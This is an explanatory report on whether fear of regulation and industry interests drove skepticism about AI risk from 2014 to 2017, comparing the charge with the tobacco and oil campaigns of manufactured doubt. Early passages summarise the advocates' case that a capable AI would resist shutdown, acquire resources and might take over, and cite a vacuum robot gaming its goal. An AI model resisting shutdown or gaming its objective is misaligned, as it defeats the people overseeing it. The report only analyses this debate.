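# Did Fear of Regulation and Industry Interests Drive AI Risk Skepticism in 2014–2017?

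## What was the dispute about, and what does the charge claim?

Between 2014 and 2017, computer scientists, philosophers and technology executives argued in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could one day become so capable that people would lose control of it. The argument centred on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more intelligent than humans at nearly all tasks. In this report, "AI risk" means the risk that very capable AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The term excludes nearer-term problems, such as lost jobs, that were often discussed at the same time.

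An advocate is someone who argues that AI risk deserves serious attention now. A skeptic doubts that the risk is real, that it is large, or that it deserves attention now. A researcher counts as a skeptic, for example, if they think superintelligence is possible in principle but see no point in working on its dangers yet.

Some advocates came to suspect that the skeptics were dismissing AI risk to protect research funding, corporate profits and freedom from regulation. This accusation (from here on, "the charge") combines several claims that need very different amounts of proof.

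### The public argument, 2014 to 2017

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. He argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and might take over the world in pursuit of its goals, even if it wasn't malicious. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit that works on the problem, explained the reasoning that December in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum. People have to give an AI system goals, and human values are very hard to specify, so the goals may leave out something that matters. A capable enough system will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. Humanity could then perish as a side effect of the system pursuing the goals it was given.

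Muehlhauser and Bostrom both expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, and Muehlhauser did not claim that it was close. They wanted research to start early because they thought the research would take several decades. Muehlhauser also cited a survey in which some of the most-cited living AI scientists gave, on average, a 40% probability that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "on balance good" and an 8% probability that it would be an existential catastrophe. Either side could use the 8% figure, since it makes catastrophe unlikely but is still alarming for a disaster of that size.

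Famous people brought the subject into the newspapers. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced the concerns of Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, to Bostrom's work, and pointed to a tweet Musk posted in August 2014. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC, in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that the "development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." The next month, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates sided with Musk while taking questions on Reddit, and said he didn't "understand why some people are not concerned".

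That same January, a conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit less than a year old. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it when it was released on 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The number of signatures later passed 8,000. Four days after the release, Musk announced a $10 million gift for the kind of research the letter described, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported.

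The letter is mild. Its signatories praise what AI might do against disease and poverty, speak of "potential pitfalls", and recommend research on making AI systems do what people want. They don't mention extinction or ask for any law or limit on development. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda behind the letter, gives the details. Most of its short-term topics are ordinary, such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and software security. Its example of a badly chosen goal is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can score well by repeatedly dumping its dirt on the floor and cleaning it up. For the long term, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compare safety research to home insurance, which a homeowner can buy because the chance of a fire seems more than negligible,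 even if a fire seems unlikely.

Signing committed people to very little, so skeptics could sign too, and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, did. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), written for the Future of Life Institute, describes how he disagreed with the advocates that December at a symposium during a large machine-learning conference. LeCun and Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, considered human-level AI so distant that they did not want to spend time on it. Ng compared the worry to fretting about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. LeCun also said that machines would not have the drives that make people harm each other, and he saw no reason why anyone would build an instinct for self-preservation into them.

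The two sides did disagree here, because the advocates argued that nobody has to build that instinct in. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't reach the goal once it is off. Ng's point about distance also doesn't directly rebut the advocates' case, which was based on how long the preparation would take. But it does matter for priorities, because if human-level AI is a century away, safety work on systems nobody can yet describe may well be wasted.

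Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told the same audience that the safety question was "both overblown and underemphasized", and that people should prepare in advance for such a large transition. Ng said he was glad that others studied the ethics of AI, though he did not want to do it himself. Conn concluded that the panel hardly disagreed that safety work was needed, and differed mostly about when to start it. Her summary deserves slightly less weight because she was writing for an advocacy organisation that had spent the year looking for common ground, but Ng's remark supports it.

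The argument continued for two more years and was sometimes less courteous. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI and another signatory of the letter, published a rebuttal of Bostrom that included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni then apologised for the quotation in a postscript. Executives such as Eric Schmidt of Alphabet and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook also voiced doubts. In 2017 Musk called for government regulation of AI, and in August Max Tegmark, the physicist who had co-written the research agenda, published *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the subject.

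### AI winters and the Lighthill report

Much of the charge against academic researchers rests on the AI winters of earlier decades, periods when disappointed expectations led to cuts in AI funding and interest. Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates the term, a play on "nuclear winter", to a public debate at the 1984 meeting of the American AI association. In the usual pattern, hype leads to disappointment and criticism, then to cuts, and interest returns years or decades later. Historians usually count one AI winter in the 1970s and another from the late 1980s into the early 1990s.

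The textbook case comes from Britain. By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which paid for AI work at British universities, had a growing number of applications to judge. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, was also pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked an outsider, the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill, for his view. Lighthill spent about two months reading and talking to people in the field. The council published his report and other scientists' replies in one volume, *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

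Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. The first was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and the second was computer modelling of the brain and nervous system. The third, building general-purpose robots, was a "bridge" that was meant to connect the other two. He found that automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, though smaller than hoped, and that robotics had produced much less. He doubted that AI was a coherent field without a working bridge. He singled out one technical cause of the disappointing results, the "combinatorial explosion". As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its pieces grows too fast for any computer to search through them.

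Lighthill also criticized the field for failing to keep its own promises, writing of the "lamentable failure of such inflated predictions". In 1972, respected scientists had written to him that a general machine intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He took such letters as a reason to check older predictions against performance. Talk of superintelligence thus hurt AI research's standing with the man advising its main British funder.

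Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly afterwards. According to the overview that opens the web edition of Lighthill and colleagues, the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, and there was no major new effort until a review meeting in September 1982.

Lighthill's role in this is less clear than the usual story suggests. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found from archival records that the council had given Lighthill preliminary guidance. He also traced the criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Bushell adds that the council was already worried about the cost of the computers and that members of the Edinburgh department were quarrelling. Some cuts might have come even without the report.

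AI researchers who remembered the AI winters could draw two different lessons from them. The first was that big claims about AI lead to disappointment, which leads to funding cuts. A warning that AI might wipe out humanity includes a big claim, since AI would first have to become extraordinarily powerful, so a researcher could dislike the warning for the same reason as any other hype. The second lesson was that AI had stalled before and might stall again, so superintelligence might be a long way off. LeCun and Ng both brought up the prospect of another winter at the 2015 symposium, and in Conn's account they meant a research wall that could take years or decades to get past. This second argument is about evidence, and someone with no grant at stake could make it too. It is hard for outsiders to tell which lesson a researcher had drawn, because both lead to the same public statement.

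### The four grades of the charge

Suppose that a computer scientist, Anna Lind, runs a university laboratory for speech recognition. A government grant pays nearly all of its salaries and comes up for renewal next spring. When a reporter asks her about Bostrom's book, she answers that superintelligence is centuries away and that worrying about it is a waste of time. Lind and the events described below are invented, but her answer resembles many real ones. What might it mean to say that she gave it because of the money?

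The weakest meaning is that Lind has a conflict of interest: she stands to lose if people take AI risk seriously. Perhaps the funding agency would attach safety conditions to its grants, or move money to other fields. Public records can establish this much. An investigator needs the grant agreement and some reason to think that the agency would react that way, and does not need to know anything about what goes on in Lind's head. For the same reason the finding says little about her. Nearly everyone who works on AI has some interest of this kind, and people with similar interests often disagree. When the Lighthill report threatened Edinburgh's funding, Donald Michie, who had founded the department, defended its work and asked for more money. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. (Longuet-Higgins held a Royal Society professorship and had friction with the department,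 so his interests were not quite the same as Michie's.)

The next possibility is biased belief, where Lind means every word she told the reporter, but the grant has shaped what she believes. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people judge arguments against the conclusion they want more harshly than arguments for it. To show it, an investigator needs evidence that Lind would have thought differently without the grant, which the grant agreement can't provide. It would help to find that her opinion changed when her funding did, with no new argument or discovery in between, or to compare many researchers with the same expertise but different funding sources. Even a clear pattern across the profession wouldn't settle Lind's own case, because she might have reached her view from twenty years of watching speech recognisers fail.

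The charge of guarded speech concerns what Lind says in public, whatever she believes. Perhaps she privately thinks superintelligence could arrive within forty years, but said "centuries" in case the grant committee read her remarks in the newspaper. Or she may have no idea, and the grant made her sound certain. A pattern across the profession is no longer enough to support the charge. An investigator needs evidence of Lind's private opinion, such as an email, a colleague's recollection or a later admission, and a reason to blame the grant if that opinion differs from her public one. People also soften their views in public for other reasons, such as not wanting to look foolish or frighten anyone. One frank email could settle the matter, but such emails rarely become public.

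The strongest version of the charge is that companies or their agents ran an organised campaign, planning and paying for the spread of doubt. For example, an association of software firms that wants to stop a bill on AI safety might hire a public relations agency, which finds Lind's interview, sends it to legislators and pays for her to give lectures. Proving this charge would require showing who paid, who received the money, what it bought and what the payer wanted from it. The payer's purpose is hard to prove because firms give money to researchers and policy groups for many reasons. A payment to Lind's laboratory would not be enough without a plan, a memo or a witness to connect it to the spreading of doubt. When such a campaign aims to delay regulation, it is usually called manufactured doubt, or the tobacco strategy.

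Proving a lower grade of the charge does not prove a higher one. The grant does not show that Lind's belief is biased, a biased belief does not show that she hid anything from the reporter, and if she did hide something, she may have acted alone. A higher grade can also be true when a lower one is false. Lind could be guarded in what she said even if her private belief was sound. The agency could build its campaign on a scientist who was sincere, unbiased and unaware of it, and might well prefer one because she would be more convincing. So failing to find a campaign does not disprove the weaker claims, which need their own evidence.

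In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum distinguished intellectual skepticism, which someone voices to understand a subject better, from politicised skepticism, which someone voices in public for some other end, such as keeping a grant or stopping a bill. This distinction is independent of the grades above because it concerns the speaker's purpose. A biased belief can still produce purely intellectual skepticism, since Lind may want only to inform the reporter and be wrong because of an influence she has never noticed. Her answer can also be both intellectual and politicised, if she believes that superintelligence is centuries away, wants the public to know it, and hopes that the grant committee will read it too. Lighthill's report has something of this mixture. He wrote what he thought of AI research, on a principle he had held for years, for a council that had to decide on grants and had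 already let him know which way it was leaning.

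## Who made the charge, and does a skeptic's motive matter?

Only a few people made the charge in print, and most of them were advocates. Their statements from 2014 to 2017 are brief and rather mild. The comparisons with tobacco and oil companies come from later writing, so they aren't evidence of what anyone alleged during the dispute.

### Accusations from 2014 to 2017

In June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a public discussion of whether AI was a threat. According to FedScoop's news report *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, accused some of the panelists of Luddism, or hostility to new technology. He said that AI could relieve problems such as world hunger, and that talking about it "in these apocalyptical terms" could turn things in the other direction.

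Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, sat on the panel. He compared AI to climate change and nuclear weapons because innovation creates all of these problems and the damage can become irreversible. He was comparing the hazards, and did not liken people who doubted AI risk to climate change deniers.

Another panelist, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, came closer to talking about motives. He said that not all researchers have altruistic intentions and that society could not leave the matter to them: "We are an arrogant crew." But Arkin meant AI researchers and roboticists in general, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

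The label "AI risk denier" dates from that November. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the ways an AI system could become dangerous, such as by mistake or because someone built it to do harm. He used the phrase "AI risk deniers" in one sentence, for critics of AI safety research who say that the supposed dangers depend on how engineers build a system and may never appear. He answered that this objection can't apply to an AI that somebody has made dangerous on purpose.

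He cited two critics, Richard Loosemore and Mark Waser, and didn't suggest that either had a financial reason for his view. In the next paragraph he remarked that militaries fund a majority of AI researchers, but he was explaining why so much deliberately dangerous AI takes the form of weapons. So the word "denier" may remind a reader of the climate dispute, but in 2015 Yampolskiy attached no motive to it and his sentence doesn't reach even the weakest grade of the charge. (He did have backers of his own. He thanked Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute for partly funding the work.)

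The clearest accusation of the period came on 24 December 2015, after ITIF published a report that treated concern about AI as Luddism. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, Russell and Tegmark (2015) wrote that Atkinson "appears to suggest that AI researchers should hide potential risks to humanity" rather than risk losing funding. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had started much of the year's discussion.

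Russell and Tegmark described Atkinson as recommending guarded speech to other people. They did not claim that any researcher had followed the advice, that Atkinson privately believed in the risk, or that anyone had paid him to deny it. They also praised ITIF's "distinguished record" of arguing against misguided policies and hoped it would return to that tradition.

Their "appears to" also matters. They wrote that Atkinson had made the same suggestion at the summer panel, but in the remarks FedScoop quoted from it, he talked about tone and didn't mention funding or tell anyone to hide a risk. By Russell and Tegmark's own summary, he stated his worry about money openly in the ITIF report, arguing that long-term safety research was unnecessary and might reduce AI funding. Readers can check an argument made openly, which they can't do with a hidden motive.

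Russell and Tegmark examined the worry that the debate would hurt AI funding and called it unfounded. They wrote that AI had attracted more investment than ever since the debate heated up, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, a new research organisation that Musk had helped to fund. They thought the greater danger to funding was that neglected safety research would lead to an accident, something like the stock market's "Flash Crash", that damaged public confidence in AI. If they were right, skeptics' funding was in less danger than some of them feared. That weakens the case for a real conflict of interest, though a researcher who wrongly expected cuts might still have kept quiet.

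Russell next took up the matter in November 2016, when he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to the article in which Oren Etzioni had quoted a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5% had answered that it would take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell and Dafoe objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this logic people should also ignore catastrophic climate change and "castigate" those who bring it up.

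This is the closest Russell is known to have come in those years to comparing skeptics with climate deniers. He and Dafoe criticised the inference that a danger can't matter yet if most experts place it more than 25 years away, but they didn't speculate about why Etzioni drew it. No known statement by Russell from 2014 to 2017 likens dismissals of AI risk to tobacco or climate denial. He spoke and wrote a great deal, so one may exist, but attributing it to him would require a date and a place.

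The most direct accusation about corporate interests came from a writer who was not siding with the advocates. In July 2017 Mark Zuckerberg called warnings like Musk's "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017), an essay that Nextgov republished from The Atlantic, explained the quarrel as personal branding. It argued that Zuckerberg had to be an optimist because Facebook needs its billions of users and its advertisers to feel at ease with software. Saying otherwise "would suggest that computers are intrinsically risky", with potentially dire results for his business.

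That amounts to a charge of guarded speech, since on this account Zuckerberg's words served his company whatever he believed. But the writer's only evidence was that the opinion suited the business, and he explained Musk's opposite opinion in the same way. Musk builds rockets, cars and tunnels, so a threat that requires heroic engineering makes his ventures look more valuable. If an observer can find a business reason for alarm as easily as for optimism, such a reason is weak evidence of why either man spoke.

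None of these people alleged an organised campaign.

### Accusations after 2017

Seth Baum gave the charge its most careful treatment in his 2018 paper, but he was writing mostly about the future. He thought companies might come to use doubt about superintelligence as tobacco companies had used doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. Large corporations were developing AI and had a financial reason to avoid regulation, and they would find plenty of sincere skeptics to quote. Scientists would also struggle to settle the question, because superintelligence does not exist yet and building one to test it might be catastrophic.

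Baum was much more cautious about the present, finding only "hints" of politicised skepticism among academics, public intellectuals and corporate leaders. He saw no advertising campaigns or other expensive operations, and noted that most skeptics, apart from Etzioni, did not attack the scholars they disagreed with.

The evidence about academics is thin. Baum relied mainly on the history of AI winters, which gave researchers a reason to play down hype. His contemporary example was the computer scientist Peter Bentley, who in 2018 urged readers not to fear AI and to marvel at the specialists who build it. That shows professional pride, which is weak evidence of worry about grants. Baum himself thought the AI boom had weakened the financial motive, since researchers weren't short of work, though those who remembered earlier busts might still feel threatened.

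Baum named the psychologist Steven Pinker as his example of a public intellectual. He considered Pinker's arguments against AI risk poorly informed and suspected that they served a larger story about human progress, but said he knew of no documentation of Pinker's motives. He named Eric Schmidt and Zuckerberg as examples from the corporate sector. His source on Zuckerberg's motive was the 2017 essay about branding, which he conceded might be conjecture, so the paper adds no independent evidence about Zuckerberg.

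Baum also summarised the paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs. In that summary, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, he wrote that some researchers "appear to profess superintelligence skepticism in order to protect" their field's reputation and funding. He had said much the same in the paper, where he called this perhaps the most significant of the hints. This is a claim about the researchers' intentions, and the summary adds no evidence beyond the paper's. He was more reserved about corporations, where he also saw hints but nothing significant.

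In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, published in October 2019, Russell complained that a great deal of effort had gone into "various forms of denial" instead of serious debate. One argument he had met was that electronic calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so nobody need worry about superhuman AI. He also discussed a Stanford report whose authors doubted that superhuman robots were even possible, and his explanation of their motives had little to do with money. "I suspect that the main reason is tribalism", he wrote, meaning an instinct to close ranks against perceived attacks on AI.

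Tribalism could bias what researchers believe or make them guarded in public, but it isn't a corporate motive or a fear for one's salary, so it is a rival explanation for the skepticism. If money were the cause, researchers' views should tend to vary with their funding, whereas loyalty might make a retired professor with no grants as dismissive as anyone. Russell offered no such test and presented tribalism as a suspicion.

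In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) went much further, writing that AI researchers, technology executives and corporations had an "obvious conflict of interest" because their livelihoods would suffer if governments restricted AI. He noted that tobacco companies had assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies had rejected concerns about climate change "despite knowing better". He also quoted a remark by the novelist Upton Sinclair, that people struggle to grasp a fact if their pay depends on missing it.

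Yampolskiy combines several grades of the charge here. He asserts the conflict of interest outright, and he is probably right about that, since few people whose career depends on a product can judge its dangers impartially. Sinclair's line is about biased belief, which keeps a man from understanding something. The tobacco and oil companies are examples of deliberate deception, which would belong with guarded speech or an organised campaign, and in Yampolskiy's account the oil companies understood perfectly well. The same person can't both understand a fact and fail to understand it, so anyone accusing a particular skeptic has to choose between biased belief and deception.

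Yampolskiy supported the stronger grades with almost nothing specific to AI, except a brief mention of senior researchers who had contacted him and his colleagues with worries about funding. He wrote that "motivated misinformation" may come from governments, thought leaders and activists. He also called skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" and listed several other explanations for their views before conflict of interest. He thought some skeptics had not read the literature or had met only weak versions of the case for AI risk, while others were experts on building AI but not on making it safe.

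Another weakness of the comparison with climate denial is that the consensus on AI risk was disputed. Yampolskiy adapted his definition of denial from discussions of climate change, describing it as doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". As evidence of a consensus, he cited the AI safety community and open letters with thousands of signatures. But the best-known of those letters was mild enough for Yann LeCun to sign, and Baum had written in 2018 that there was no consensus on superintelligence. Yampolskiy partly conceded the point, writing that "skepticism" was a reasonable word for doubt about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence was weaker and nobody could yet test them.

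Two years later Yampolskiy was more careful about motives. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) wrote that they "cannot in good faith comment" on whether any skeptic's argument had an ulterior motive, and suggested that readers look into the question on both sides. The retreat was only partial. They had promised in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", and they invited readers to ask why anyone would push an otherwise weak argument so hard. That is a risky way to detect a motive, because honest people often make weak arguments and the two sides disagree about whether the skeptics' arguments are weak.

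Tegmark made the tobacco comparison too, but only after 2017. In May 2023 he pointed a journalist to a study likening large technology companies to tobacco companies, according to Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023). After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, he blamed industry lobbying for governments' waning interest in the most severe risks, and recalled how long the tobacco industry had delayed regulation. This comes close to alleging an organised campaign, but it concerns companies' conduct in the 2020s.

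Russell's recent criticism is aimed at different targets, accusing companies of recklessness and governments of neglect. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that governments that let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" were failing in their duty. Neither accusation explains why a computer scientist in 2015 thought that superintelligence was far away.

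These accusers were also not independent of one another. Tegmark and Russell wrote together. Tegmark's institute helped fund Yampolskiy's 2015 paper, and Baum commented on a draft of it. Yampolskiy's 2021 remarks on motivated reasoning drew partly on Baum, who had taken his evidence about Zuckerberg from a magazine essay. Later accusations often repeat earlier ones in stronger words, with little new evidence about anyone's motives.

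### When a motive matters

Skeptics can reply that the charge is ad hominem because it attacks the person, not the argument. As far as arguments go, they are right. Loosemore, one of Yampolskiy's original "deniers", argued that the doomsday scenarios are incoherent, because an AI unstable enough to behave that way could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answered that a system which pursues the wrong goal efficiently can be extremely stable. A reader can judge that exchange without knowing who pays Loosemore.

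Advocates have made the same complaint against skeptics. Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack on Bostrom, and Etzioni agreed in his reply that both sides should avoid such attacks. Russell objected again in 2019 to Etzioni's claim that people fear new technology because they don't know what it will do to them. He called it a "classic ad hominem argument" and said it was also implausible, since Alan Turing and Bill Gates were among those who had raised concerns.

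A skeptic might call Russell inconsistent because his own remark about tribalism also concerned motives, but he made it only after noting that the Stanford report "provides no arguments or evidence whatever" for its claim that superhuman machines were probably impossible. When respected people assert something without giving an argument, there is nothing to rebut, and it is fair to ask why they said it. Using motives to dismiss an argument that someone did give would be much harder to defend.

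Much of the skepticism reached the public as expert testimony. When Andrew Ng said that human-level AI was very distant, he was drawing on years of work that a legislator or a newspaper reader could not check. Anyone who believed him because of that experience was relying on his word. An expert's word is evidence only if the expert would probably have spoken differently had the facts been different. A motive can matter because it may lead the expert to say the same thing either way.

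In an example with invented numbers, a legislator thinks AI risk is equally likely to be real or unreal, and she asks an expert with nothing to gain or lose. Even disinterested experts make mistakes, so this one would deny the risk with probability 0.9 if it were unreal and 0.3 if it were real. In 200 such situations, with the risk unreal in 100 and real in the other 100, the expert would deny it in 90 of the unreal cases and 30 of the real ones. Since 90 of those 120 denials are correct, the legislator should think it 75% likely that the risk is unreal after hearing a denial.

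The legislator next asks Anna Lind, the invented speech researcher who depends on a government grant. Suppose Lind's interest makes her deny the risk with probability 0.95 if it is unreal and 0.8 if it is real. Over the same 200 situations, she would make 95 correct denials and 80 mistaken ones, so a denial from her should raise the legislator's estimate that the risk is unreal from 50% to about 54%. Lind may know as much as the other expert, but the legislator learns very little from her denial because she would probably have made it either way.

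Even so, her denial makes it slightly less likely that the danger is real. Learning that a skeptic has an interest makes their denial weaker evidence against the danger, but not evidence for it. A denial would be evidence for the danger only if the speaker were more likely to make it when the danger was real than when it was not. A company might behave like that if it paid for public doubt only after its own scientists had confirmed a danger, as Yampolskiy's phrase about the oil companies suggests. Nobody in 2015 could have confirmed the danger of superintelligence in that way, because no such system existed to study.

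The calculation also depends heavily on the figure of 0.8, which a conflict of interest alone can't establish. The legislator may know about Lind's grant without knowing whether it affects her answers. If she thinks there is an even chance that it has the effect described above and an even chance that it has none, she should average the two sets of probabilities, which gives 0.925 and 0.55. Lind's denial then raises the probability of "unreal" to about 63%. Evidence of biased belief or guarded speech would lower that figure towards 54%, and evidence that Lind's views don't follow her funding would raise it towards 75%.

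Several weak witnesses can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. In this example, seven experts like Lind who each denied the risk for their own reasons would together outweigh the single disinterested expert. But if all seven feared the same funding agency, or shared the loyalty that Russell suspected, their agreement would count for much less. A long list of skeptical AI researchers, or of advocates, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears if a common interest shaped their answers.

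Critics have pointed out that people who warn about AI risk have interests too. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argued in April 2026 that AI executives have departed from the tobacco companies' method of demanding more research, and that talk of existential risk now serves the industry instead. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some researchers suspected a survey's funders, who had backed campaigns about existential risk, of influencing its questions. Anyone who discounts Lind's denial because of her grant should apply the same scrutiny to a warning from a researcher funded by the Future of Life Institute.

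If the legislator ignored everyone with a stake in AI, she would lose most of the available expertise. Baum pointed out that outside experts assess the dangers of tobacco, while much of the relevant knowledge about AI belongs to the people who build it. He compared this to having the agronomists who cultivate tobacco study whether it causes cancer. The legislator therefore has to decide how far to discount what the people who build AI tell her. To do that, she needs evidence of how their interests affected their beliefs and public statements, and the accusers mostly did not provide it.

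## How was manufactured doubt proved for tobacco and climate change?

Advocates who compared AI risk skeptics to tobacco and oil companies were citing two cases in which suspicions of manufactured doubt were proved only after outsiders obtained the companies' own files.

The best-known history of manufactured doubt is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. They traced how a handful of scientists disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and global warming, insisting each time that the science was too unsettled to justify regulation. In their account, these scientists cared less about money than about keeping government out of the market. An investigator who looks only for payments may therefore miss people who manufacture doubt for ideological reasons.

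### Tobacco

In December 1953 the heads of nearly all the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War* the executives feared their industry would not survive. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, helped them set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which was to keep repeating that nobody had proved smoking causes disease.

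According to the Center for Public Integrity, the executives also agreed to say that scientists were making "sensational accusations" to attract research funding. The scientists they planned to accuse turned out to be right about cancer.

On 24 December, Hill & Knowlton sent the executives a memo with questions to raise in public. One of them, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), was why lung cancer had risen most among men when smoking had apparently grown most among women. That question is reasonable, and a campaign of doubt can consist largely of reasonable questions, so its wording alone won't reveal it. The committee's first-year budget of $1.2 million and its support from 23 Hill & Knowlton employees are better evidence.

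The committee introduced itself in January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which opened by calling the link between smoking and disease a "theory" that had received wide publicity. *Jan. 4, 1954*, an annotated copy in a public archive, quotes court papers saying that the advertisement ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million Americans. It listed 14 tobacco companies and trade associations as sponsors but did not disclose the role of Hill & Knowlton, which ran the research committee, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

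None of this proved deception, because an executive in 1954 might have sincerely doubted the new studies. In the most famous internal document, from 1969, someone at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product". The writer, whose identity is uncertain, called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy.

SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* includes some of the surrounding text, which is about adding defensive messages to cigarette advertisements. The writer added that a controversy would create an opportunity "to put across the real facts about smoking and health." The memo is therefore strong evidence that the writer wanted to create a controversy, but weaker evidence that the writer knew cigarettes were dangerous.

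Other files help show what the companies knew and how they worked together. In July 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine was addictive. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, wrote that the industry had defended itself with "a single strategy" for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch's *Roper Proposal* reports that he described this strategy as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it." Of these files, Panzer's memo is the closest to a confession, because he describes both the doubt and the coordination as deliberate.

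Most of the files became public through theft and lawsuits. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, stole the Yeaman memo and other papers. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, the papers went to Congress and to Stanton Glantz, an anti-tobacco professor in San Francisco, who received them from a sender calling himself "Mr. Butts". *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of medical journal articles on the papers, called them "our first look at the inner workings" of the industry. Settlements with American states in 1998 forced the companies to release far more of their records. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents.

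The federal government sued the major cigarette makers for racketeering in 1999, in *United States v. Philip Morris*. The parties spent four years gathering documents and testimony, and the trial took another nine months. In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found that the companies had known for fifty years or more that smoking caused disease and had repeatedly denied it in public, according to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*. She also found that they had concealed research on addiction.

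The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler found a decades-long conspiracy but imposed only minor sanctions. An appeals court upheld part of the decision and set part of it aside, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that the companies did not publish the corrective statements Kessler had ordered until 2017 and 2018, more than sixty years after the "Frank Statement."

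### Climate change

In December 1997, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, an agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions. A few months later, the American Petroleum Institute, the largest US oil and gas trade association, had a plan to change public opinion about climate science. People from Exxon, Chevron, the electric utility Southern Company, and conservative and libertarian groups helped draft it, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

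The American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* aimed for a majority of Americans to recognise "significant uncertainties" in climate science. It defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised these uncertainties and the idea had become conventional wisdom. The drafters planned to poll the public before and during the campaign. They expected to spend several million dollars, and their audiences included journalists, policymakers and teachers.

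The American Petroleum Institute team also proposed a data centre in Washington, set up as a "non-profit educational foundation" with respected climate scientists on its advisory board. Its first staff would be on loan from companies and associations with a stake in the issue, but a newspaper reader who saw the centre quoted would have had little reason to connect it with Exxon.

Someone leaked the plan in April 1998, while it was still a draft. The draft proves that companies and policy groups worked together on a scheme to spread doubt, but not that they carried out all of it. It also doesn't prove that the drafters were dishonest, since they might have believed that climate science was as uncertain as the plan claimed. To settle that, investigators needed to know what the companies had heard from their own scientists.

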